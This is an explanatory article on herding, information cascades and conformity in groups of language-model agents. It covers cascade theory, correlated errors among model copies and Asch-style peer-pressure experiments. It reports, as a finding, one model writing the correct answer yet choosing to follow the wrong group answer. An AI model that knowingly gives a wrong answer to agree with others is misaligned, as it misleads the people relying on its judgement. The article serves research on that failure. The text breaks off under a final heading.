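# Herding in groups of AI agents: when and why they converge on the dominant signal

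## What does herding mean for a group of AI agents?

Herding in a group of AI agents is agreement that arises because the agents follow one another. People increasingly run AI agents in groups, and they tend to take a group's agreement as a sign that the answer is right. It often is, but ten agents can also agree because the first two happened to pick the same answer and the others followed, or because all ten run on a model with the same bias. From outside, the agreement looks the same in each case.

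### What one agent can see of another

A language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that acts or answers repeatedly, each time based on the text it can read at that moment, which is called its context. The context usually holds the agent's instructions, the task, the output of any tools the agent has used, and notes from earlier steps. Two agents running on the same model can still behave differently if, for example, one is instructed to look for security holes and the other for slow code. For that reason, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, favour comparing whole configurations, including memory, tools and history, over comparing models alone.

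In a multi-agent system, some of what one agent writes enters the context of another. An agent may read other agents' messages, their votes or scores, a running count of who chose what, or files in a shared folder. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes one common arrangement. Several worker agents each return a score and a reason. An orchestrator, a coordinating component that is often another language model, merges these into one shared state and broadcasts it to all the workers, who then score again. In the paper's code-writing version, four reviewers rate a program for security, efficiency, correctness and readability, and a generator rewrites the program in response, so by the second round each reviewer is reading code already changed by the others' comments.

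When earlier agents' choices become the signal that later agents see, the system has a feedback loop. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, treat such loops as a normal feature of multi-agent systems. There will probably be more of these loops. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on work in shared codebases and markets, and expects contact between agents to grow as a result.

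### Convergence, conformity, herding and cascades

The dominant signal is the cue in an agent's context that is most frequent, prominent, confident or recent, whether or not it is accurate. It might be the option that nine of ten messages recommend, the item at the top of a list, the one confident claim among several hedged ones, or the latest message.

Convergence is a rise in agreement within a group, whatever the cause. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of thirty years of economic theory, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out that behaviour can converge even when nobody learns from anyone else, for instance because a choice is more beneficial when others make it too.

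An agent conforms when it changes its answer towards that of its peers because of what they said or chose. Ganesh and colleagues instead use "conformity" to mean a fall in the variance of the group's scores from one round to the next, which can happen without any agent conforming in the first sense. For example, if the generator fixes a bug and all four reviewers raise their scores to 5, the variance falls because each reviewer has responded to a better program, not because any of them has given way to another.

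Herding is convergence that results from agents following one another. It is measured by how much the agents' choices as a group differ from the choices they make when they cannot see each other. Bikhchandani and colleagues warn that the word has several meanings in economics. They call any run of choices in which everyone acts alike from some point on a herd, even if the group has looked at all the evidence and got the answer right.

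An information cascade is a narrower case of herding, in which later agents follow earlier ones regardless of their own information. Economists have a formal model of how rational agents end up in one. *Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning* (2010) explains that every cascade produces a run of identical choices, but not every such run is a cascade. Agents can keep picking the same option while each choice still adds a little to what the next agent can infer, whereas in a cascade new choices add nothing.

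When agents converge, it is also hard to tell whether the cause is a cascade of reasonable inferences or a simple preference for agreement. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) makes this point about human groups, where copying others because their behaviour looks like evidence and copying them out of an innate tendency to conform produce very similar patterns of behaviour.

Correlated error occurs when several agents make the same mistake without interacting, because they share a model, training data or sources.

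### Ten agents and two libraries

Suppose an engineer asks ten agents whether a new project should use Alder or Birch, two database libraries (packages of reusable code). All ten agents choose Alder. This could have happened in at least three ways.

The agents may have had good evidence. Each ran the project's tests on both libraries, Alder passed, and Birch lost records under heavy load.

The agents may instead have copied each other. Suppose the test results were mixed, and about half the agents would have picked each library if they had answered independently. But they answered in turn, and each could read the earlier answers. The first two happened to pick Alder. The third saw two votes to none and went along, and by the time the tenth agent answered, the count was nine to none. The unanimous vote then reflects the independent judgement of perhaps two agents.

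Alternatively, the agents may never have seen each other's answers, and each wrote Alder because they all ran on a model whose training text mentions Alder far more often than Birch.

Researchers have observed something close to the habit story. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models an open-ended request to write the first code for a database project, 100 times each, in a fresh session every time. One library, SQLAlchemy, appeared in 99 or 100% of the responses from every model. That alone doesn't prove bias, since SQLAlchemy may be a good choice. Stronger evidence comes from 305 benchmark tasks whose reference solution did not use the numerical library NumPy. The models used it on 192 of them.

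Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models can have different habits. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests and found that its most common single choice was to build its own solution instead of adopting an existing tool. This habit differs from the one Twist and colleagues found, but separate runs of the agent still shared it.

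### Why the private vote matters

The engineer can't tell from a ten-to-none vote which story is true, and asking the agents how confident they are is unlikely to settle it. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on groups of similar AI systems, notes that correlated failure can look exactly like genuine agreement, with every agent highly confident in the same conclusion and none flagging a problem.

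To measure herding, the engineer needs an independent baseline, which is how the same agents choose on the same task when they can't see anyone else's choices. If the agents were copying, this private vote comes out near five to five, and the herding is the difference between that and the group's vote of ten to none. If the private vote is also ten to none, the agents agreed without herding.

Good evidence and shared bias still look alike, because both give a unanimous private vote. To tell them apart, the engineer has to rerun the baseline with changed evidence, for example by swapping the two libraries' test results. Agents that were following the evidence will switch to Birch, while agents with a shared bias will repeat their original choice.

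| Why all ten chose Alder | Private vote | Private vote after swapping the test results |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 10–0 for Alder | 10–0 for Birch |
| Copying | about 5–5 | about 5–5 |
| Shared bias | 10–0 for Alder | 10–0 for Alder |

Real groups will mix these causes, and the baseline is noisy because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so some groups will be unanimous by chance. If each agent on its own picks Alder with probability 0.8, ten agents who never see each other will all pick Alder in about 11% of groups (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). One unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of herding, but repeated unanimous votes from a group whose members privately split eight to two are strong evidence.

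In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked the agents in a failed multi-agent task to vote on which component had caused the failure. The agents voted on the same recorded sessions under four conditions: after reading only the log, after writing their own assessment, after reading everyone's assessments, and after questioning one another. Reading the others' assessments made the agents converge on the same culprit, often the wrong one. They were more accurate when they voted straight after writing their own assessment, before reading the others'. This counts against the explanation that they converged because the observations in the others' assessments gave them better evidence.

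### How often copies of one model fail together

Correlated error can be very large. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured it in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. In their version, each player secretly follows one of two conventions about what a hint means. Language models read transcripts of the opening rounds of 250 games and had to say which convention each player followed. Three copies of a model read the same transcript without seeing each other's answers.

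Where the transcript held evidence about a player, a single copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong about 11% of the time. If the three copies erred independently, all three would be wrong together in about 0.15% of cases. They were wrong together in 9%. Beaumaster and Schrater convert this into a number of effective observers:

n_eff = ln P(all wrong) / ln P(one wrong)

The formula gives 3 for three independent observers and 1 for three that always err together. Three copies of Opus 5.5 scored 1.11. OpenAI's weaker GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.64, with one copy wrong 32% of the time and three copies together wrong 16% of the time. Opus 5.5 was far more accurate than GPT-5.4-mini when each worked alone, but only modestly more accurate in groups of three.

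Most of the overlap in failures comes from case difficulty, since almost any reader would misjudge some of the transcripts. Using copies of the same model adds to the overlap. Copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as case difficulty and the model's accuracy could explain. Teams of different Claude models didn't have this excess, but they still failed together on difficult cases.

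The experiment also included a version of the swap in the table above. When a player had received no hints, most copies answered "A", the convention that came first in the prompt. Beaumaster and Schrater then exchanged the definitions under the two labels, and players without hints still mostly answered "A", which is consistent with a habit of choosing that label regardless of its definition.

In a large forecasting tournament, human forecasters who had received the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. Two forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were both wrong about 1.15 times as often as two from different teams. Forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random, so this is only an association. Copies of one model, by contrast, share errors even without communicating.

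*Odds Law* (2026) gives a more general formula for voting groups. If n voters have correlation γ between their votes, the group's vote share concentrates about as sharply as that of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1 the ten library agents are worth about 5.3 voters, and at 0.5 they are worth 1.8. Adding agents helps surprisingly little, since a thousand of them at 0.1 are worth about ten. (This yardstick concerns the spread of votes and the Hanabi figure concerns joint failure, so the two numbers are not interchangeable.)

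Buying models from different companies reduces the problem less than one might hope. Tieman and Markou cite evidence that models from different leading laboratories pick the same wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent. They call an extra vote from a model with the same weaknesses "nominal redundancy". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that a small number of similar models will power many of the world's agents.

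Herding and correlated error can also reinforce each other. In the code-writing system of Ganesh and colleagues, review cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half, but certain kinds of flaw became more common over successive rounds in programs the reviewers had rated fit to deploy. The generator kept reintroducing flaws that the reviewers tended to miss, and the reviewers became more confident as their scores converged. Using different models for the generator and the reviewers did not eliminate this pattern.

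### The structure around the agents

How much a group herds depends partly on the agents and partly on the arrangement that connects them. A structural constraint is a feature of the system, outside the agents themselves, that fixes who sees what, in which order, how choices combine, or which rules the system enforces. The main kinds are these:

- Visibility. The library agents might see nothing of each other, or a bare count, or full reasons and test logs. In the theory that Bikhchandani and colleagues review, agents who can see all their predecessors' private evidence eventually settle on the right choice, while agents who see only what their predecessors did may settle on the wrong one.
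- Order of speaking. Agents may answer all at once or in turn, and somebody has to decide who goes first.
- Network. Each agent may read all the others, or only two neighbours, or only a coordinator.
- The rule for combining votes. A simple majority turns a split of six to four into a clean win for Alder. A rule that demands unanimity sends the four dissenters back to reconsider.
- The mix of models. Ten copies of one model bring one set of habits, and five different models may bring several.
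- Enforced rules. Software can withhold every vote until all ten agents have committed to an answer. This differs from an instruction to "think independently", which is only more text in the context and which an agent may or may not follow.

Every group of agents has some structure, so a group can only be "unconstrained" relative to others. An engineer who lets ten agents chat freely has still given them one thread, with messages in some order and the newest in a particular place. A public counter is also a structure, and a list sorted by popularity is a stronger one. Hashemi and colleagues treat these as separate experimental conditions: hidden counts, visible counts with shuffled titles, and visible counts with titles sorted by popularity. A finding that agents herd "spontaneously" therefore always applies to agents in some such arrangement.

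### When convergence is a good thing

Convergence can still be useful. Ten agents working on one codebase do better if they all use the same library, because otherwise they have to maintain code for both. If Alder and Birch are about equally good, following whoever chose first is an easy way to decide.

Following others can also spread information. If one agent finds that Birch loses records, the other nine ought to change their votes. An agent that never changed its answer after reading a colleague's test log would avoid herding, but it would also fail to use such evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly argue that humans and other animals learn from each other because others often know something valuable. In the experiments of *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), conformity among language-model agents made groups more reliable under balanced conditions but entrenched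 errors when early biases dominated.

In some tasks, the agents need to do different things. If ten agents all search the same part of a program for bugs, nine of them are mostly wasting their time. In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues study games in which players gain by acting differently from one another. They prove that identical learning agents with identical starting points get stuck in an equilibrium that is often worse for everyone than one in which they take different roles. This happens even if the agents don't see or copy each other.

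## Why does following others sometimes lead a whole group astray?

A group can settle on the wrong option even when every member reasons well and wants only to be right. Two economics papers, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), showed this with models in which people choose one after another. Each person can see what the earlier ones chose, but not what they knew. People in these models follow earlier choices because those choices are evidence about which option is right, not because they gain anything by agreeing.

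### How a cascade starts

Suppose the engineer's agents choose between two libraries, Alder and Birch, one after another. One library is better, and at the start it is equally likely to be either. Each agent runs a private test that points to the better library 70% of the time, and the tests' errors are independent. The agent then picks the library that is more likely to be better, given its test result and the choices it has seen. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test.

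The first agent has only its own test result, so it follows that and picks, say, Alder. The second agent can infer that the first test favoured Alder. If its own test agrees, it picks Alder too. If its own test favours Birch, the two results cancel out, and it follows its own and picks Birch. Either way, its choice reveals its test result to every later agent.

Now suppose the first two agents both picked Alder. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, each test in favour of Alder multiplies the odds that Alder is better by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Two such tests give odds of 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84.5%. If the third agent's own test favours Birch, the odds of Alder being better fall back to 2.33 to 1, a probability of 70%. The third agent therefore picks Alder whatever its own test shows.

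This starts the cascade. The fourth agent knows that the third would have picked Alder in any case, so it learns nothing from that choice. That leaves it in the same position as the third agent, and it does the same, as does every agent after it, so a thousand agents may pick Alder based on only two tests.

If the first two agents split, their tests cancel and the third agent is back where the first one began. Only the lead of one library over the other matters:

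| Alder's lead so far | Own test favours Alder | Own test favours Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | picks Alder | picks Birch |
| 1 | picks Alder | picks Birch (a tie, so it follows its own test) |
| 2 | picks Alder | picks Alder |

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore learn as much from a public tally of the difference between the two counts as from the whole sequence of choices.

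### How often the cascade is wrong

To find the chance of a wrong cascade, take the agents two at a time. Both tests in a pair are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases the pair splits and the process starts again. The chance that the first pair to agree is wrong is therefore

P(wrong cascade) = 0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 15.5%

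Cascades also start early. On average one begins after about 3.4 choices, and only 1.3% of groups are still without one after ten.

Each agent that joins the cascade improves its own chances, because it would be wrong 30% of the time if it ignored the others. But the group makes poor use of its members' test results. If 100 agents ran their tests and voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would fail to pick the better library in only about 2 of every 100,000 groups. When the 100 agents choose in a queue instead, they do about as well as five agents voting privately, whose majority is right 83.7% of the time.

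Banerjee calls the cause a "herd externality". An agent that joins the herd makes a good choice for itself, but that choice doesn't reveal its own evidence to the agents who choose later. In his model, people who didn't yet know their places in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice, so that those early choices would reflect each person's own evidence.

The same evidence can lead a group to different conclusions depending on the order in which it arrives. If four tests come out Alder, Alder, Birch, Birch, the group settles on Alder, but if they come out Birch, Birch, Alder, Alder, it settles on Birch.

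The 15.5% also depends on how agents treat a tie. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, a person with balanced evidence flips a coin, and the model's formula gives a wrong cascade about 24.7% of the time. Coin flips make wrong cascades more likely because a second agent whose test favours Birch will pick Alder half the time, and the third agent can't tell this from real support. In a later review, Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude from this that a little overconfidence can help a group. Someone who overrates their own evidence follows it in a tie, which benefits everyone later in the queue.

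### Small leans and slightly better leaders

Banerjee gives an example in which a slight shared preference leads a whole group astray. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, A and B, and all start out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each also receives a private signal, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's, so she relies on her initial belief and also goes to A, as does everybody after her.

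With this lean, A needs a lead of only one to start a cascade, while B still needs two. If signals are right 70% of the time, a group ends up at A in 38% of the cases where B is better, and at B in only 11% of the cases where A is better. Copies of one model could easily share a lean of this size, and anyone looking at their individual answers would consider it too small to mention.

Shared errors also make it more likely that the first two tests are both wrong. The chance is 9% if the tests err independently and 19.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

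A better-informed first speaker can also make the group less accurate. Suppose the first agent's test is right 71% of the time, everyone else's is right 70% of the time, and everyone knows these rates. Every later agent then defers to the first, so the group is wrong whenever the first agent is, which is 29% of the time instead of 15.5%. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy described in the Talmud, which says the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from least to most senior.

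### Do people behave this way?

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model on people. Participants took turns seeing a private draw from one of two urns, without knowing which, and publicly guessing the urn. Correct guesses earned money. Rational cascades formed in most of the rounds where early guesses gave later participants reason to follow. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and extended it to groups that decide by majority rule and to settings that reward conformity. They also observed substantial cascades.

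Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments in which even financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

These results fit the theory, but a run of identical guesses need not be a cascade. To tell the difference, Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, asked participants for their beliefs as well as their choices and gave them signals that varied continuously in strength. They also fitted a model that allows for errors in earlier decisions. The simple model leaves out such errors, which should matter a good deal, because someone who thinks the first two people may have made mistakes has less reason to follow them.

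### What breaks a cascade

The simple model is extreme because agents see only earlier agents' choices, which reveal little about the test results behind them. If each agent can also read those results, every new test still adds evidence, and a long enough run of results favoring Birch will overturn any early lead for Alder.

A single piece of public evidence can break a cascade. Suppose two tests favouring Alder started a cascade, and a thousand agents have since followed it. Someone then publishes one test, no better than any agent's own, that favours Birch. This cancels one of the two original tests, so the next agent whose private test favours Birch faces a tie and picks Birch. The thousand followers don't affect this result because their choices contained no information.

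Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional news of this sort would help. If signals are right 75% of the time and people break ties by flipping a coin, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

Even a suspicion that the facts have changed can end a cascade. In the review's example, there is a 5% chance that the better option changes after the hundredth choice. The next person then relies on their own signal again, and the group ends up switching in over 9% of cases, nearly twice as often as the better option changes.

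Stronger private evidence also works. An agent that reproduces a bug in which Alder destroys data will ignore a lead of two, or even two hundred. Bikhchandani and colleagues report a theorem by Smith and Sørensen that a long sequence of rational agents is certain to learn the truth eventually if and only if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, even if such signals are rare. Learning may take a very long time, though, and a group that learns slowly enough will look stuck from outside.

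Allowing finer-grained answers usually helps too, but not always. Suppose the truth is 0 or 1, each agent names a number, and its penalty is the squared distance from the truth. If signals are right 70% of the time and agents can only answer 0, ½ or 1, the first agent does best by saying ½ whatever its signal, because its expected penalty is 0.25, against 0.30 for following the signal. Its answer reveals nothing about its signal, so the next agent faces the same choice, and everyone says ½. With five evenly spaced answers, the group's typical error falls from 0.5 to under 0.2. But when signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 possible answers don't reduce the error. Asking agents for a probability instead of a vote should therefore help most when their evidence is fairly good.

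### From one agent's habit to the group's outcome

Language-model agents may not reason this way. An agent might follow a count without estimating how reliable the earlier agents were. A response curve plots the probability that an agent takes an option against the share of others it sees taking it, without assuming why the agent responds as it does. The curve describes only one agent, and Hashemi and colleagues stress that social influence need not produce a cascade without a feedback loop. When there is a feedback loop, the shape of the curve largely determines where the group ends up.

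The simplest shape is a straight line:

P(A) = a + (1 − a − b)ρ

Here ρ is the visible share of A. The number a is a floor, the probability that an agent picks A even when it sees nobody else doing so, and b is the same floor for B. One can think of an agent that picks A out of habit with probability a, picks B out of habit with probability b, and otherwise copies a choice at random from those it can see. (If some agents are more visible than others, ρ becomes a weighted share.)

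The average share stops moving when P(A) equals ρ, which gives

ρ* = a / (a + b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the share of agents choosing A will average two thirds across groups in the long run, whatever share chose it at the start. If all the agents choose again every round, a group's share moves on average 30% of the way toward two thirds each round.

Recovery is much slower when the agents see a running total of every past choice. Each new choice then shifts the overall split less than the one before, and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to n^−(a+b) after n choices. With the same floors, a gap of 20 points after 100 choices will still be about 10 points after 1,000. If the floors add up to only 0.02, the early lead is practically permanent.

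Individual groups can be far from the two-thirds average. If N agents revise their choices one at a time and have equal floors below 1/(N + 2), the group spends most of its time near unanimity and occasionally drifts to the other side. This threshold is about 8% for ten agents and about 1% for a hundred. Larger groups of this kind therefore look less herded, even though each agent copies just as much.

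Without floors, each agent picks A with probability equal to A's current share, P(A) = ρ, and nothing pulls the group back. A fixed group that keeps copying will end up unanimous, and A's chance of winning equals its starting share, so if six of ten agents begin with A, A wins 60% of the time. If choices are instead added to a running total, A's share settles at a random level. When that total starts with one vote for each option, every final share is equally likely.

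### When agents exaggerate the majority

The second shape is an S. Agents near an even split respond strongly to a small majority, and the curve flattens out as the majority approaches 100%. Let m be A's lead, meaning A's share minus B's share, so that m runs from −1 to 1. A common form of the curve is

P(A) = (1 + tanh(βm)) / 2

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. The lead stops changing when

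m = tanh(βm)

Physicists use the same equation for a simple model of a magnet. If β is 1 or less, its only solution is m = 0, and the group drifts back to an even split. If β is above 1, the even split becomes unstable and two new solutions appear. At β = 1.5, the new solutions are m ≈ ±0.86, so about 93% of the group is on one side.

At β = 1.5, small leads grow, because agents who see 60% choosing A will choose it about 65% of the time. In a large group where everyone chooses again each round, a split of 55 to 45 becomes about 79 to 21 after five rounds. With straight-line copying and equal floors, such a lead always shrinks on average.

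So far the agents have had no view of their own about which option is better. A preference for A adds a constant h inside the function, so that m = tanh(βm + h). A weak preference makes A the more likely winner, but the group can still get stuck on B. At β = 1.5, the preference is strong enough to prevent this when agents who see an even split choose A more than about 60% of the time. A large group that starts on B will then move to A, whereas at 55% it can stay on B indefinitely. The same agents might therefore lock in on an arbitrary choice between two similar libraries but correct themselves when one library is plainly better.

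| Response curve | Lock-in | Early advantage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line with floors | none that lasts, though small groups may stay near unanimity for a while | fades, slowly if agents see a running total | towards a/(a + b), faster with higher floors |
| Straight line without floors | a fixed group always ends unanimous | sets the odds of winning | none |
| S-shaped, β of 1 or less | none | fades | towards an even split |
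| S-shaped, β above 1 | a large majority on one side | a small lead grows | only if a shock or chance reverses the lead, or agents clearly prefer the other option |

One way to tell the shapes apart is to compare groups of different sizes. With floors and a straight line, larger groups stay closer to their long-run average. With an S-shaped curve and β above 1, larger groups keep the same majority for longer, because more agents have to switch sides by chance before the majority changes.

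Public evidence can distinguish S-shaped conformity from a true cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasise that a cascade is no stronger after a thousand choices than after three, whereas agreement that comes from a preference for conformity gets harder to break as more people join. An experimenter can publicly give the same small piece of contrary evidence to groups with small and large majorities. Both groups should be about equally easy to dislodge if the agents are reasoning their way into a cascade, but the larger majority will be harder to dislodge if they are following the majority for its own sake.

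## Does a single AI agent give way to its peers, and to which signals?

Researchers estimate an agent's response curve with an exposure test. The agent first answers a question alone. The experimenter then adds other answers to its context, presents them as coming from peers, and has the agent answer again. In most of these tests, the experimenter invents the peers and writes their answers, and so controls how many there are, how they sound and whether they are right.

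The design goes back to the psychologist Solomon Asch. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes how Asch put one real participant in a room with seven to nine actors and asked everyone which of three lines matched a fourth. The actors answered first, and on some trials they all named the same plainly wrong line.

### Asch's line test with language models

In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) adapted this test for twelve open models that can read images. The models, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Ovis families, had 3 to 34 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model saw a picture of a reference line and two other lines, A and B, and had to name the matching line with a single letter. Two further tasks used coloured squares and boxes of dots. The prompt then listed up to ten wrong replies from earlier "participants", such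 as "I think the answer is B".

The experimenters used only images on which a model picked the right letter with certainty when it saw no replies, so the error rate started at zero. It rose in every model as the number of wrong replies increased. In most models it was still rising at ten wrong replies, and in some it came close to 100%. In a few of the larger models it levelled off at three or four. People's error rate levels off at about the same point, but at only 30 to 40%.

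Conformity depended heavily on how much the peers agreed. When a fifth of the peers' replies were right, Qwen2.5 32B's error rate fell markedly, and when half were right, the peers' influence almost disappeared. The models also conformed more on harder images. After accounting for difficulty, their confidence in the right answer had no consistent effect.

In one variation, the prompt stated either that the other participants would see the model's answer or that they would not. Most models conformed more when their answer was public, by nearly 20% in Gemma3 27B, although Qwen2.5 32B showed no significant difference. An agent that treats its peers' replies as evidence should behave the same way in both cases, so at least part of the effect seems to come from something other than learning from peers.

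Dolan (2026) noted in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that the study was still awaiting peer review in August 2026. The study also required one-letter answers, which left the models no room to reason first.

### How sure the agent was to begin with

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) varied how plausible the peer's answer was. They took the probabilities that an agent assigned to each option in a multiple-choice question, then had a single peer give the agent's first choice, its second choice, the option it found least likely, or an option drawn at random according to those probabilities.

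| The peer's answer | Agent changed its answer |
|---|---|
| Agent's own first choice | 3% |
| Agent's second choice | 48% |
| Random draw | 33% |
| Agent's least likely option | 29% |

These are averages over six sets of questions, and the results varied widely between sets. When a peer gave the second choice, agents changed 9% of their answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 69% on a set of opinion questions.

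Cho and colleagues conclude that herding depends on the gap between an agent's confidence in itself and its confidence in its peers. They measure confidence in a peer as the probability the agent gave to the peer's answer before seeing it, regardless of how sure the peer sounds. An agent with a small gap was therefore already torn between two options.

An agent has good reason to switch when a peer names its close second choice. Suppose it gives its first choice 45% and its second 40%, or odds of 1.1 to 1. A peer whose answer shifts the odds toward the second choice by a factor of 2.33, like one test in the library example, is enough to reverse them. At 90% and 5%, the odds are 18 to 1, and the agent should keep its answer after hearing the same peer. Careful reasoning would therefore produce roughly the high switching rate seen for second choices. The switching in the last row of the table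 is harder to defend. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, agents switched to the option they had found least likely, or at least away from their own answer, 25% of the time because one peer named that option.

The second part of the study varied how the peers' answers were presented. The best predictor of whether an agent switched its answer was the number of peers who agreed with it minus the number who disagreed. This difference is also all that matters in the simple cascade model. When the prompt gave the split as counts or percentages, agents switched often if most peers disagreed with them and seldom otherwise. When it listed the peers or their answers one by one, agents mostly kept their answers once three or more peers agreed with them. Adding reasons to the peers' answers produced the most switching overall, though it made almost no difference on opinion questions. Agents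 also switched more when the disagreeing peers came first in the list.

### Do the models recognise the test?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers, criticizes experiments of this kind. It cites Cho and colleagues as an example of "pseudo-interaction", in which a lone agent reads a summary such as "10 others chose A" without interacting with any other agent.

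The other objection is that Asch's experiment is famous and described in language models' training data, so a model that recognises it may reproduce the known result. When the auditors gave six frontier models the instructions from each study and asked for its purpose, the models inferred it correctly in 65.2% of cases. Studies of conformity and peer influence did worse than most, and only about 16% of them went unrecognised by at least half of the models. The auditors also judged that about half of all prompts constrained the agents in ways that predetermined the outcome.

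They then reran five well-known experiments under stricter conditions, and the published effects often vanished or reversed. The effects they tested included the distortion of messages passed along a chain and the formation of balanced social networks. These are group patterns, so their disappearance doesn't show that a single agent ignores its peers. The recognition test also doesn't show that recognising an experiment changes a model's behaviour. A model that can identify Asch's experiment when asked to may not recognise it when only asked about lines.

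*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested that step by running an Asch task with and without naming the experiment. When the experiment wasn't named, every model's conformity was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Naming it changed nothing for two Llama models, one of which never conformed in 120 trials either way. But it made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conform, and in some responses that model wrote down the correct length but added that it would follow the group anyway.

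This supports the auditors' suspicion for at least one model. It also conflicts with the results of Bellina and colleagues, whose prompts did not name Asch either. The answer format may explain the difference, since a model that must reply with a single letter cannot first write out the correct length and check it against the group's answer. Neither result should be taken as typical of how an agent behaves.

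*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) avoided the problem of scripted peers by studying live debates between agents. It counted how often an agent abandoned a correct answer. This was most likely when no other agent had started with the same answer, and became less likely as more agents agreed. The pattern fits conformity, but an agent that stands alone is often facing a question that its model answers inconsistently, so it might have changed its answer without hearing from anyone.

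### Answers that would have changed anyway

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, independently answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. They disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, and each copy answered those again in three separate runs: once after being told to reconsider, without seeing the other copies' answers; once after seeing the other copies' actual answers; and once after seeing both those answers and the reasons for them.

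This produced 5,200 agent-question pairs. Agents changed 37% of their answers when they simply reconsidered, and 47% when they saw their peers' answers. Without the 37% baseline, the entire 47% would have looked like peer influence.

Hao and colleagues count a change as strict conformity only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer when it saw one. Of the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone, 960 (29.3%) met this standard.

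Even that figure probably includes some chance changes, because an unsteady agent can happen to repeat its answer in the one run without peers. In the published counts, the agent changed its answer in 1,094 pairs when it saw its peers' answers but not when it reconsidered alone. In 581 pairs, it changed its answer only when it reconsidered alone. If peers had no influence, these two numbers should be about equal. The difference of 513, about 10% of all pairs, is too large to be chance. It is a rough estimate of peer influence and may be too low, since in some of the 581 pairs the agent may have kept its answer because its peers agreed with it.

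The size of the correction varies with the model and the prompt. On the same kind of question, with no peers present, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. On a different set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more thorough baseline. Before any peers appear, the model fills in the blank in a sentence many times, to measure how often it picks each word on its own.

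*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models whose peers unanimously gave a wrong answer. When models abandoned a correct answer, they switched to the peers' answer in 84% to 89% of cases, depending on the question set. In one set without multiple-choice options, 88% of the new answers repeated the peers' wording exactly. If the models had been wavering at random, their new answers would have varied more.

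Agents do move towards what their peers say, though less often than raw rates of change suggest. It is less clear that this requires peers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compared a wrong answer from one named speaker with a wrong answer inserted into the context without any speaker. The named speaker moved the models 51.3% of the time, and the bare text did so 91.6% of the time. Much of what looks like deference may therefore be a response to text that keeps mentioning an option. The result is similar in a group of agents, because peers produce such text, but hiding their names would do little to prevent it.

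Conformity in this sense can also be useful. Of the 960 cases that Hao and colleagues count as strict conformity, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. Exchanging reasons did not make the group's majority vote more accurate. It was right on 77.35% of all the questions both when the agents had read each other's arguments and when they had reconsidered alone.

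### The number of peers

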